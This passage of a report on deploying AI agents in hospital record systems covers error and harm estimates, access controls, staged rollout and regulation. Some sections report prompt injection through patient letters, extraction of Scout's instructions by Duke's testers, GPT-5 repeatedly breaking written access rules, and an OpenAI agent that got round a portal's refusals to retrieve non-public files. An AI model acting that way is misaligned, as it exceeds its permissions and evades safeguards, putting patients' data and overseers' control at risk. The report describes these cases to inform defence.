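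In 1,286 assessments, reviewers found 149 harms, of which 2 were major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. But the VA defined minor harm as involving no injury, no extended hospital stay and no higher level of care. On the NCC MERP scale, many of those 95 cases might fall into category C or D, which don't count as harm.

| | Share of 11,000 orders | Share of 1,286 assessments |
|---|---|---|
| All 149 harms | 1.4% | 11.6% |
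| The 54 major and moderate harms | 0.5% | 4.2% |

The 5% in the worked example falls within this range, but the range is wide and none of the four figures is a reliable estimate of P2. Staff re-entered orders after they discovered the problem, which presumably prevented some harm. The department's deputy secretary also argued that the radiology orders, about 77% of the total, should not have counted as unfilled, but the inspector general disagreed.

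### Comparing classes of error

A single average across all errors hides large differences between them. The table compares the main classes of agent error, using ratings based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Error | How visible it is | Patients affected | Plausible worst harm | Best check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented code | Easy for software to see, but a search may just return nothing | One, or everyone the query should find | A clinician treats an empty result as proof that nobody is at risk | Look up every code in the correct edition |
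| Valid but wrong code | Low, because the code looks normal | One for an order, a whole group for a query | A patient gets the wrong drug | Compare the code with an approved set and show its name beside the user's words |
| Wrong patient | Low for a clinician if the value is plausible, high for software | Often two | Fatal treatment meant for someone else | Match the patient's identifier in every request and result |
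| Misreported value | Low unless the value is absurd | One | A fatal dose | Have software copy the value from the record |
| Omission | Very low | One for a summary, many for a list | A fatal reaction to a drug the patient is allergic to | Check for specific facts or patients that should be there |
| Skipped check | Invisible in the answer, clear in the trajectory | Usually one | A drug that the patient's test results would have ruled out | Block the order until the agent has looked up the result |
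| False report of completion | Low, because the answer looks finished | Usually one | Urgent treatment never starts | Read the record again after the action |
| Wrong cohort | Very low | Tens to thousands | Late diagnosis of cancer in people who missed screening | Compare the total with known counts and open charts inside and outside the list |

The chain has so far counted one patient per error, but an error that affects many patients can change the result. Suppose that 19 of the 20 errors that get through in the first column of the worked example affect one patient each, and the last is a medication review list that omits 80 patients. If the chance of harm is 5% for each of the 19 patients and 1% for each of the 80, the expected number of harms per month is 0.95 from the 19 errors and 0.8 from the list, or 1.75 in total. The list adds almost as much risk as all the other errors together,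 so a hospital should count the patients exposed to errors as well as the queries that contain errors.

ISO 14971 also requires evaluating all the remaining risks together, because several acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. For example, if eight classes of error each have 0.2 expected harms a month, the total is 1.6 expected harms a month, or about 19 a year.

### Why accuracy and safety need separate tests

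A more accurate system can make more dangerous mistakes. The radiology study by Wind and colleagues measured both accuracy and high-risk errors on 200 written multiple-choice questions. A radiologist reviewed every answer option in advance and marked those that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or mismanagement. Choosing a marked wrong answer counted as a high-risk error. The researchers tested 34 language models on their own computers under six conditions.

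The last column counts risky errors made with high confidence, meaning the model tended to give the same answer when asked repeatedly. The high-risk share of wrong answers can be calculated from the two columns before it.

| What the models received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | High-risk share of wrong answers | Confident risky errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 45% | 8.0% |
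| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% | 44% | 1.6% |
| Clean evidence plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 47% | 2.3% |
| Text from a simple search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 40% | 5.7% |
| Report from a multi-step agentic search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 47% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 41% | 6.0% |

Clean evidence cut high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%, by far the largest improvement. This evidence was an explanation, usually about two sentences long, that the radiologist wrote knowing the correct answer. No hospital could supply such an explanation for a real question, and Wind and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what better evidence could achieve.

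Accuracy and safety improved together in that comparison, so on its own it doesn't show that they need separate tests. The two search methods are better evidence. The multi-step search was more accurate than the simple one (78.1% to 76.0%), but it led to slightly more high-risk errors and noticeably more confident ones. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would have chosen the multi-step search.

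With clean evidence, the models made far fewer mistakes, but each remaining mistake was about as likely to be high-risk as before. When the models were given only the question, their confidence averaged 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors, a gap too small for a hospital to filter out risky answers by confidence.

The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. When a second, less experienced radiologist labelled the same options, the two radiologists agreed on the high-risk label for only 59.8% of them. In addition, the questions tested radiology knowledge, whereas a record agent has to find facts about a particular patient.

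*GlobalDentBench* (2026), a dental benchmark, found a similar mismatch in written answers to case questions. It separated reversible harm from severe harm, and the models ranked differently on the two. A model with fewer unsafe answers overall didn't necessarily have fewer severe ones. The rate of severe errors was highest in questions on drugs, safety and patients' general health, averaging 14% of answers, although other topics had more unsafe answers overall. A hospital testing a record agent should likewise report results for drug questions separately.

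### Why a benchmark can mislead in either direction

Taking a figure like the 2% in the worked example from a published benchmark could make an agent look much more dangerous or much safer than it is, depending on the benchmark.

Hard questions are one reason a benchmark can overstate risk. PhysicianBench's tasks, for example, came from cases that doctors had sent to specialists, whereas most questions in daily use are probably simpler. Suppose that 95% of an agent's queries are routine, with a consequential error rate of 0.5%, and 5% are hard, with a rate of 30%. The overall rate is then about 2%:

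> 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 30% ≈ 2%

The hard questions cause about three quarters of the errors in this example. A benchmark of only hard questions would give an error rate of 30%, and one of only routine questions would give 0.5%. Neither figure would be a good estimate of the hospital's error rate.

Published scores also go out of date as new models appear, and usually overstate current error rates. But an upgrade can change which errors an agent makes as well as how many. Wind and colleagues argue that a hospital shouldn't record a new model as a safety improvement until it has measured the errors again. In their study, the input the models received explained 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, and the model family explained only 8%.

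Benchmarks can understate risk because their data are often tidier than a hospital's. Claude Opus 5.5 got its perfect score on structured questions with the help of worked examples, which an agent at a hospital with undocumented local codes wouldn't have. Real records also contain outdated letters and contradictory notes. In the radiology study, one distracting sentence increased high-risk errors by about a third, from 2.6% to 3.5%, while accuracy fell by only 1.6 points.

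The wording of a question can matter too. The Finnish researchers asked their questions in two versions with the same meaning. In 38 of 1,664 pairs, the model got one version right and the other wrong. A benchmark with only one, carefully worded version of each question can't detect this.

Patients also differ between hospitals, which affects both how often an agent makes errors and how likely each error is to cause harm. A children's hospital needs different dose limits and normal ranges, so an agent tested on adults may make more errors there. A kidney clinic might see no more potassium errors than other clinics, but each one would be more likely to cause harm. Averages can also hide worse results for some groups. Joyce and colleagues describe tools for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that underestimated the risk in non-white patients because of skewed training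 data.

An accurate local estimate can become wrong even if the agent doesn't change. Staff who see it handle routine questions well may start to ask it harder ones. If hard questions grew from 5% to 10% of the total in the example above, the consequential error rate would rise from about 2% to 3.5%, and the number of such errors at the hospital would rise from about 200 a month to 345.

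## What access should an agent have, and when should it be widened?

An agent can't place a wrong order if the record system doesn't accept orders from it. Hospitals can only estimate how many errors their software and clinicians will catch, but they can decide exactly which records an agent may read and what it may change. But an agent that sees less of the record can miss something important or fail to notice that its answer is absurd.

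### What the model can see and do

| Design | Benefit | Remaining risk | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a query but never sees patient data | Can't leak or misquote patient data | The query selects the wrong patients | Comparison with hand-written queries on local records, counting patients missed and wrongly included |
| Reads records under the user's own permissions | Can answer questions about notes, letters and results | Misread or missing facts, and instructions hidden in the text | Answers compared with the chart, and deliberate attempts to reach other patients' data |
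| Drafts changes for a person to approve | A person can stop an error before it takes effect | People approve drafts without checking them | The share of seeded errors that reviewers catch, and the time they take with and without drafts |
| Writes to the record directly | Nobody has to wait for approval | Errors take effect at once | Error rates for each kind of write, and proof that staff can find and undo every change |

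ClinQueryAgent has no access to patient data, so it could not detect that its query for people on pancreatic enzymes had returned people on a breast cancer drug. Bayer's ASCENT agents can inspect the data and revise their queries, which helped the stronger models avoid such errors. A hospital could compromise by showing the model only patient counts. The software should hide very small counts, because a count of one can reveal a diagnosis if the query describes a recognisable person.

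Several hospitals already let a model read patients' charts. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, an agent at Duke University's hospitals that answers questions about one patient at a time and links each claim to its source. It keeps no memory between tasks and can't run a task across a group of patients. In a randomised trial in late 2025, Scout cut the time clinicians needed for a task by 37.6% without making their results less accurate or complete. Reviewers checked 187 of its claims and found no fabricated content, although by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 1.6%.

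Drafting may save less time than hospitals expect. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 doctors at a large academic hospital answered 919 messages and used the AI's draft for 58% of them. Replies that kept much of the draft took 153 seconds, compared with 157 for replies written from scratch, a difference that could be due to chance. Drafts may still make the work less tiring. At Stanford, doctors could edit or ignore AI-written discharge summaries, and most found them useful, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*. They reported some omissions and inaccuracies but few hallucinations.

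Letting an agent write directly to the record removes the last chance to stop an error. The hospital needs separate evidence for each kind of write, because an agent that files notes reliably may still order the wrong dose.

### Limits that the record system enforces

Telling a model to read only one patient's record doesn't stop it from reading others. In tests by Hong and colleagues, GPT-5 kept breaking written rules until software started rejecting the offending requests. The record system should therefore enforce the access limits.

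*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes how access is limited for an AI assistant at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a Brussels hospital that uses Epic's record software. When a doctor opens the assistant from a patient's chart, Epic issues an access token, a digital pass that the assistant must present with each request. The token covers only that patient, and only data that both the doctor's role and the assistant's settings allow. Epic rejects any request from the model for another patient's results.

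A hospital still has to test such limits. Duke's security team examined Scout from January to April 2026. Its testers tried to extract one patient's data while working on another's, and failed. But they found that an early standalone version relied entirely on the record system to decide which patients a user could see, so a single fault in that system could have exposed other patients' data. Duke fixed this before the wider launch.

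### Whose login the agent uses

An agent that uses a doctor's login can do anything the doctor can, and the audit log may not show which of them acted. If all agents share one account, the log may not show who asked for the data. It is safer to give each agent its own identity and have every request name both the agent and the user. The record system then permits only what both are allowed to do. If the doctor may prescribe but the agent may only read, the agent can't prescribe on the doctor's behalf.

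Many health care organisations appear to run AI agents under clinicians' logins. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) discusses a survey of 250 American health care leaders that the research firm Vanson Bourne ran for Imprivata. In clinical work, 35% of their organisations ran agents under clinicians' identities, 46% used a mix of these and separate accounts, and 16% used only separate accounts.

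None of these limits helps with an agent that connects without the hospital's knowledge. In the same survey, 72% of leaders said that staff deployed AI tools or agents without formal IT approval at least occasionally. That figure is a share of leaders, not of tools, and it covers other AI tools as well as agents. Imprivata has an interest in the result because it sells software for managing agents' identities. Brinsa notes that Imprivata's report ends with a product pitch and doesn't state the response rate or how the firm recruited respondents.

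The survey also found agents in production at 28% of organisations, whereas *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI* (McHugh and Higley, 2026) puts the share at 3%, probably because the two define an agent differently. *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 86% of leaders felt confident that they could control their agents, but only 17% thought their existing identity systems were sufficient without changes. A record system can block unregistered software that connects to it directly, but it will have more trouble detecting an agent that works through a clinician's open session.

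### Access that nobody ended

A case in Ontario shows why access needs an expiry date. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) describes an online meeting on September 23, 2024, at which hospital doctors discussed patients with liver disease. Otter.ai, an AI note-taker that the hospital had not approved, joined and recorded the meeting, then emailed a summary and a link to the transcript to people on the invitation list. The transcript included the names, diagnoses and treatment of seven patients.

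The Otter account belonged to a doctor who had left the hospital in June 2023. He had used his personal email address for the meeting group, against hospital policy, and the organiser had never removed him from the invitation. When he installed Otter in September 2024, it found the meeting in his calendar. The hospital asked all 65 people on the list to delete the email, and 53 confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital too.

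The hospital has since blocked such tools on its own network, but that would probably not have stopped a former employee's account from joining. The commissioner's office recommended two steps that would have helped more: hosts should admit each participant by hand, and the hospital should check that people lose all access, including calendar invitations, when they leave. The office also told the hospital to ask Otter directly to delete the data, because the hospital had left this to the former doctor, who never replied.

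The note-taker could only listen and send email. An agent with access to patient records could do far more with forgotten permissions, so its access should end when the task ends, and automatically when the user leaves. In *Health care's emerging risk*, Bettelheim (2026) quotes Imprivata's chief medical officer, who similarly wants credentials that let an agent do one task for a limited time.

### The cost of narrow access

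Least access means giving an agent only the data and actions its task requires. This limits the damage from a mistake or an attack, but it can also cause silent errors. During the Saint-Luc pilot, one doctor noticed that the assistant seemed to retrieve imaging reports but not pathology results. The hospital had not indexed the pathology results correctly, so the assistant left them out.

Time limits can have the same effect. Duke replaced Scout's option to search a patient's whole history with a two-year window. Whole-history searches had a median cost of $1.51 per task, compared with $0.13 for 30-day searches. But a three-year-old note describing a bad reaction to a drug now falls outside the window. An agent with limited access should therefore state what it searched, since "No reactions found in notes since December 2024" is much safer than "no known reactions".

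### Text that contains instructions

A language model receives both its instructions and the patient's record as text, and it can't reliably distinguish the two. A patient's message or a letter from another clinic might contain a sentence that the model treats as an instruction. Bettelheim reports experts' concern that an outsider could use such a sentence to make a doctor's agent look up sensitive information. An agent could also act on text written without malice, such as "please stop the warfarin" in an old letter it reads while preparing today's orders.

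The software can label notes and messages as data and tell the model not to follow any instructions in them. That reduces the risk, but the label is only another instruction, so the hospital should assume that the model will sometimes follow the text anyway and limit what the agent can do next. For example, an agent that has read an outside letter shouldn't be able to send data out of the hospital or place an order without approval. At Saint-Luc, the model runs on the hospital's own servers and doesn't need an internet connection to answer questions about patients.

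A model's instructions aren't a safe place for secrets. Duke's testers found that requests written in an unusual way exposed more of Scout's instructions than intended.

The software also has to handle requests that the record system refuses. Brinsa describes an OpenAI agent that was researching public spending on medicines in Australia in June 2026. A government statistics portal kept refusing its requests, so it found another way in and retrieved non-public files. Officials said no personal data appeared to have been taken. If a request is badly formatted, an error message can help the agent correct it. But if the agent lacks permission, the software should stop the run and alert someone.

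### What to log

The trajectory shows what an agent did, but investigators also need to know the conditions under which it acted. The log should record the user, the patient, the agent's identity and permissions, and the versions of the model, instructions and code sets. If someone approved a draft, the log should also show what they changed.

Duke logs every use of its saved Scout tasks, including the response and its sources, so it can find the users affected when a defect appears. Its security team also required that others be able to verify the logs independently, and Duke now sends them to a separate system, where a fault in the agent's software is less likely to destroy them. The logs contain patient data, so they need access limits too.

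### What hospital deployments have measured

Three hospital systems have published accounts of expanding from a small group of users to a large one. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, which lets Stanford clinicians ask questions about a patient's chart.

| System | Early users | Wider use |
|---|---|---|
| Saint-Luc assistant | 28 senior doctors, 482 conversations in one month | 1,028 users, 14,910 conversations from May to October 2025 |
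| ChatEHR | 15 users in January 2025, about 150 by June | 1,075 trained users, 23,000 sessions in the three months from September 2025 |
| Scout | 867 users from September 2025 to early July 2026 | 1,768 more in the 29 days after the July 2026 launch |

By July 2026, ChatEHR had more than 3,400 active users, according to Shah Lab, the Stanford research group behind it. These numbers show that clinicians want such tools, but not that the answers are right. Griot and colleagues chose not to measure time savings or effects on patients.

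Pilot doctors rated 5.8% of the Saint-Luc assistant's answers, but after the hospital-wide launch users rated fewer than 1%. Of those 190 ratings, 90 were positive and 100 negative. Griot and colleagues suggest that the pilot volunteers were unusually engaged, and they doubt that ratings alone can support continuous monitoring. Ratings can also be misleading. One pilot doctor gave an answer a thumbs up but commented that it described a patient's eye-muscle surgery incorrectly.

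At Stanford, Shah and colleagues sampled 10% of ChatEHR conversations from September to December 2025 and used software to check each fact in the summaries against the patient's record. The 719 summaries each contained an average of 0.73 hallucinations (statements with no support in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradicted it). Half of the summaries had at least two errors, but 72.6% of users' ratings for summaries of a patient's history were positive. Some of the errors were probably trivial, and the software may have flagged acceptable wording, but it would be unwise to treat a positive rating as evidence of accuracy.

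The rates had been almost the same in the July 2025 pilot, at 0.74 and 1.75. Stanford's executives reviewed the pilot's findings in August and approved the launch, so they presumably considered these error rates acceptable for a tool whose users had to verify its output. Shah and colleagues don't give an error rate that would have stopped the launch. A hospital should set that limit before it sees the results, because rejecting a popular tool afterwards is much harder.

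### Widening access in stages

A cautious hospital could widen an agent's access in five stages and agree in advance what would permit or halt each step. The hospital should base the error limits on its own estimate of harm.

| Stage | What would permit the next step | What would halt it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test: the agent answers past questions on a copy of local records | Consequential errors below the agreed limit, with separate results for drugs, single patients and lists | Access to a patient outside the task, or errors that nobody can explain |
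| Silent running: it answers current questions, but clinicians don't see the answers | A similar error rate on live data, and complete logs | Missing data, or a clearly higher error rate than in the retrospective test |
| Small pilot: a few trained users see its answers | Users catch enough seeded errors, and random samples confirm the error rate | A serious error that affects care, or users who stop checking |
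| Wider read access: more users, then more kinds of data | Several months of stable error rates | An error rate above the limit, a gap in the logs, or an untested model change |
| Limited writes: one kind of reversible entry, with approval | A separate test for each further kind of write | A write to the wrong patient, a duplicate order, or a change that staff can't trace |

The retrospective test needs a safe place to run. According to *CCM and KLAS Research Report* (Pennic, 2026), 93% of health systems use AI, but fewer than half have a dedicated data environment for testing it. The hospital also has to test each use separately. In Stanford's early pilots in 2024, two-thirds of the summaries for an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, but only one in eight of the shift summaries for nurses were.

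For silent running, a practice could send the agent a copy of each request its data analysts answer, then compare the agent's list of patients with the analyst's. This would expose local problems, such as missing pathology results, before anyone relied on the agent. Some differences will be the analyst's mistakes, and if the agent finds a patient who should have been on a recall list, someone needs to tell the practice. Silent running can't test whether clinicians will notice the agent's errors, so a small pilot still has to follow.

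Duke has written thresholds for widening the use of saved Scout tasks. Before a task can be shared among about five people, it must be tested on at least five patient cases and succeed in more than 85% of them on accuracy, completeness and relevance. If only five cases are used and each is scored pass or fail, the task must pass all five, because four out of five is only 80%. A task that works 55% of the time would pass all five about once in 20 attempts. For up to about 20 users, the team must evaluate at least 30 runs. Even if 30 runs had no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would still be about 10%.

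Those thresholds are reasonable for a few clinicians who check every answer, but meeting them would be weak evidence for a wider release. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated them. Duke also requires continuous automated fact-checking and audits by a model judge for tasks available to everyone. Only two of 752 saved tasks had reached that level by August 2026.

The slow expansion gave Duke time to find two defects before the main launch. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge summary task noticed that the model sometimes misread doses written in words and added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, so only reviewers who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the error. Duke told the model to copy medication details word for word and never calculate doses, and later extended this rule to every Scout task. In May, testers found that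 Scout could, in rare cases, answer without evidence if one of its search components failed partway through. Duke moved the evidence check to just before the final answer and now tests for this fault before every release. Scout had been in limited use for more than six months when clinicians found the first defect, so a one-month pilot could easily have missed both.

An agent's write access should start with entries that staff can remove, such as draft notes or worklist items. Permission to write orders should come much later, after the agent has been tested with timeouts and delayed entries, which could lead it to place the same order twice. Even a removable entry can cause harm if someone acts on it before it is removed, so approval should come before the write.

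### How much to sample

Since few users report errors, someone has to read a random sample of answers. Suppose reviewers read 200 answers a month and normally find a consequential error in four of them (2%). The hospital decides to halt the agent if they find eight or more such answers in a month.

| Answers read | Halt at | Chance of halting if the error rate is still 2% | Chance of halting if it has doubled to 4% |
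|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 errors | About 5% | About 55% |
| 800 | 24 errors | About 3% | About 94% |

By reading 200 answers, the hospital has little better than an even chance of detecting in any one month that the error rate has doubled. Reading 800 is much more reliable but takes 67 hours at five minutes each. The hospital could focus on high-risk questions, such as those about drugs, or use a model judge to select extra answers for review. It should keep some of the sample random, because the judge will miss some kinds of error.

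Some events are serious enough that an agent should be halted the first time they happen. One order placed in the wrong patient's chart is enough reason to turn off the agent's ability to place orders until someone has explained the error. Staff also need to know how to work without the agent, or they will be reluctant to halt it.

### Re-testing after an update

The results of earlier stages don't automatically carry over to a new model. For each of its automations, which are fixed tasks such as screening patients for hospice care, Stanford keeps a set of past cases with clinician-approved answers. It reruns these cases whenever a supplier updates or retires the underlying model. It also periodically re-extracts some of the same patients' records, which can reveal changes in the hospital's data even when the model hasn't changed.

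Saint-Luc tests each new model on internal tasks and on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Doctors known as "champions" then use the model in practice for a fixed period before the hospital accepts or rejects it. The trial by champions is valuable, but a good MedQA score is only weak evidence that a model can find the right entry in a patient's record.

A hospital can reduce the work of re-testing by running the old and new models on the same recent questions and having clinicians read only the answers that differ. This will quickly reveal new errors, but it will miss errors that both models make. After a major update, the new model should also go through silent running and a short pilot before it replaces the old one. It shouldn't inherit the old model's permission to write until it has passed the tests for each kind of write.

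Re-testing an agent after its model changes is harder when a supplier runs the model. *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare now integrates with Epic. Before connecting such a product, a hospital should find out whether the supplier can change the model without notice. The contract should guarantee the hospital enough notice to re-test and, ideally, let it keep the old version until it has finished.

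### What technology leaders are holding back

Hospital leaders seem most reluctant to let AI act without human oversight. In a survey described in Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI*, 62.5% named misinterpretation of data as the top risk of unsupervised AI, and 75% said they relied on people to validate AI output. The percentages the article highlights are all multiples of 12.5, so the survey may have been very small. Clinicians also miss many errors, so human validation provides limited reassurance.

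Some leaders are also delaying tools that only read data. Denise Zabawski, chief information officer of Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25* that the hospital has been slow to connect ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to its systems because it first wants to finish security work on its shared files. That seems sensible, since a folder with overly broad permissions may go unnoticed for years because nobody thinks to open it, but an AI search tool could show its contents to anyone who asks a related question.

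## What must be shown before an agent goes live, and to whom?

A hospital that widens an agent's access in stages chooses its own tests and judges the results. The law adds requirements that differ considerably between countries. As of December 2026, an American hospital can often switch on an agent that summarises test results without showing any regulator how accurate it is. An English hospital must write a safety case first, though no regulator has to approve it. The requirements also depend largely on whether the software is a medical device, which is determined mainly by what its maker intends it to do.

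### United States: when software is a device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device. One kind helps run a health care facility, for example by analysing business data or information about patient populations. Another supports clinical decisions, but must meet four criteria in the statute to be excluded. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's nonbinding guidance, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The FDA issued it on January 6 and reissued it with a small correction on January 29.

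| The software must | What this means for a record agent |
|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring equipment | It may use a radiologist's report but not the scan |
| Work with medical information | A potassium result of 4.0 mmol/L qualifies |
| Support or give recommendations to a health care professional | A list of treatment options passes, but a single directive fails, and so does advice to patients |
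| Let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation | The clinician needs the relevant information and enough time to consider it |

The fourth criterion matters most for agents. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by stating who the software is for, what data it uses, how they built and tested it, and what is missing or unexpected in the patient's data. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. In the FDA's public briefing *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that software using a large language model may meet the criterion if it gives clinicians enough to review.

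This is mainly a test of disclosure. One of the FDA's examples is a program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Even if it is very accurate, it counts as a device because it doesn't adequately disclose which information it took from the patient's record or which factors most influenced its suggestions. A less accurate program that disclosed all of this could escape regulation.

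The criterion also works better for wrong facts than for missing ones. An agent can report that a search failed or covered only two years, but it can't warn the doctor about a missed allergy if it hasn't detected the omission.

Software that gives only one recommendation fails the third criterion. But since January, the FDA has said it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider.

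If an agent is a device and no exemption applies, its maker generally has to show the FDA evidence of safety and effectiveness before selling it. If the maker concludes that the agent isn't a device, it doesn't have to show the FDA anything, though it can ask the agency for an opinion.

### HIPAA's limits on access

HIPAA, the American health privacy law, applies whether or not the agent is a medical device. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to limit their use of patient data to the minimum necessary for the purpose. This limit doesn't apply when a provider requests data for treatment, or when someone discloses data to a provider for treatment. Within a hospital, managers must still decide which staff need which data and restrict access accordingly. An agent that counts patients for planning can't rely on the treatment exception, so it shouldn't read whole charts if codes and dates are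 enough.

A hospital also needs a contract with any outside company that handles patient data on its behalf. The hospital must analyse the security risks, give each user a unique identity and record activity in its systems. Unique identities and activity records are much harder to do properly when an agent works under a doctor's login.

The hospital doesn't submit these documents to anyone before launch, but federal investigators can ask for them after a complaint or a breach. An agent can satisfy HIPAA and still report the wrong potassium level, because the law protects patients' data but sets no standard for the accuracy of answers.

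### European Union: device rules now, AI rules later

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating patients. The MDCG, a group of representatives from all member states, explains this boundary in its non-binding *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised June 2025). Software that only stores data, runs simple searches or aggregates population data is not a device. A search that interprets records, for example to identify medical findings, goes beyond a simple search.

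Rule 11 of the regulation sets the software's risk class. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, the maker must show its evidence to a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products before sale. For most class I software, the maker declares compliance itself.

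The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI it classes as high-risk. According to the MDCG (2025), an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if a notified body has to assess the device. A lawyer quoted in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* says the threshold is roughly class IIa.

One of those duties is human oversight. The maker must design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority. But the Act sets no minimum share of errors they must catch, so a hospital could appoint a trained overseer without checking whether that person notices mistakes.

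The oversight duty doesn't apply to medical devices yet. The EU postponed it in an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two dates for high-risk AI:

- December 2, 2027, for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage and decisions about who is eligible for public health services
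- August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices

The Council of the EU (2026) explains in the amendment that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also confirms that a system already on the market by the relevant date can stay there without new obligations unless its design changes significantly. Hospitals shouldn't count on this exemption for agents, because suppliers often replace the underlying language model, and that could well be a significant change.

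The rules may change again before 2028. The amendment lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements where device law provides equivalent protection. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) describes a separate December 2025 proposal to make device law the primary framework for medical AI.

### England: a safety case from the maker and another from the hospital

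In England, the NHS standard DCB0129 applies to makers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy it. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* describes following them as legally required. Patient Safety Learning's *NHS England review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* traces that duty to the Health and Social Care Act 2012. The standards can apply to software that isn't a medical device. According to NHS England, a maker that has followed ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, must still meet DCB0129 where it applies.

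Each organisation appoints a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in managing these risks. It keeps a hazard log, which records what could go wrong, why, and what the organisation has done about it. It also writes a safety case, which the clinical safety officer approves. An entry in the hazard log for an agent that summarises results might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
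|---|---|
| Hazard | A doctor treats a patient on the basis of an old potassium result |
| Possible causes | The agent omits the date, or the newest result hasn't reached the server |
| Possible harm | A dangerous heart rhythm |
| Controls | Software prints the date beside each value and warns if the server is behind |
| Evidence | Tests with delayed results, and a check of 500 dates against the laboratory system |
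| Remaining risk | Severity major, likelihood very low |
| Owner | The clinical safety officer |

The maker gives its safety case to the hospital, which uses it to prepare its own. Neither standard requires a regulator to approve either document in advance, so the hospital decides whether to go live. If the software is a medical device, the maker must also meet British device law.

NHS England is reviewing both standards to keep them practical and up to date with new technology. The consultation ran from June 29 to September 11, 2026, according to *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. There seems to be no revised version yet, so the 2018 versions remain in force.

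### Voluntary guidance

American hospitals can use voluntary guidance for the many agents that the FDA doesn't review. The Joint Commission, which accredits most of these hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published it jointly in September 2025. They ask hospitals to set up AI governance, protect privacy, secure their data, assess risk and bias, monitor quality after launch, report safety events and train staff. A hospital that did all of this well would have much of the evidence for a safety case. But the guidance covers how to manage AI in general and doesn't set the accuracy an agent must reach before launch.

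The National Academy of Medicine published five draft conditions for safe care in a July 2026 commentary. They are governance that works across organisations, enough staff and usable data, solutions that patients and front-line workers help design, automatic measurement of safety, and financial and legal incentives that favour safety. A hospital can't use them as a launch checklist, because they are written for a national health system and the commentary is mostly about using AI to make care safer. The condition on incentives is still relevant, because a supplier whose contract leaves all liability with the hospital has less reason to pay for better testing.

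### The rules applied to three agents

| Agent | United States | European Union | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts patients for planning | Not a device | Not a device | Probably outside both DCB standards if the total doesn't affect anyone's care |
| Summarises one patient's results | Usually not a device if it only reports results or meets all four criteria | Unclear, but at least class IIa if it is a device meant to inform treatment | Both DCB standards apply, and it may be a device |
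| Drafts a medication order | A device if it chooses the treatment, though the FDA may not enforce the rules | A device of at least class IIa if it recommends treatment | Both DCB standards apply, and it is probably a device |

Suppose a manager planning next year's drug budget asks the agent how many patients take semaglutide. Privacy law applies in all three places, but device law doesn't require proof that the number is right.

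The rules that apply can change when someone clicks on the total and opens the list of names. If staff use the list to decide whom to call for a medication review, a missing name can harm a patient. In England, the DCB standards would apply. In the EU, the software may have become a medical device because it no longer just aggregates population data. If a public body used the list to decide who was eligible for a service, the AI Act's Annex III might apply too. In the United States, the FDA's examples of unregulated software include reminders to order a blood test for patients with diabetes, so the list could stay outside device law if clinicians could review the basis for it. The query might be identical in every case, so a hospital has to monitor how staff use the answers.

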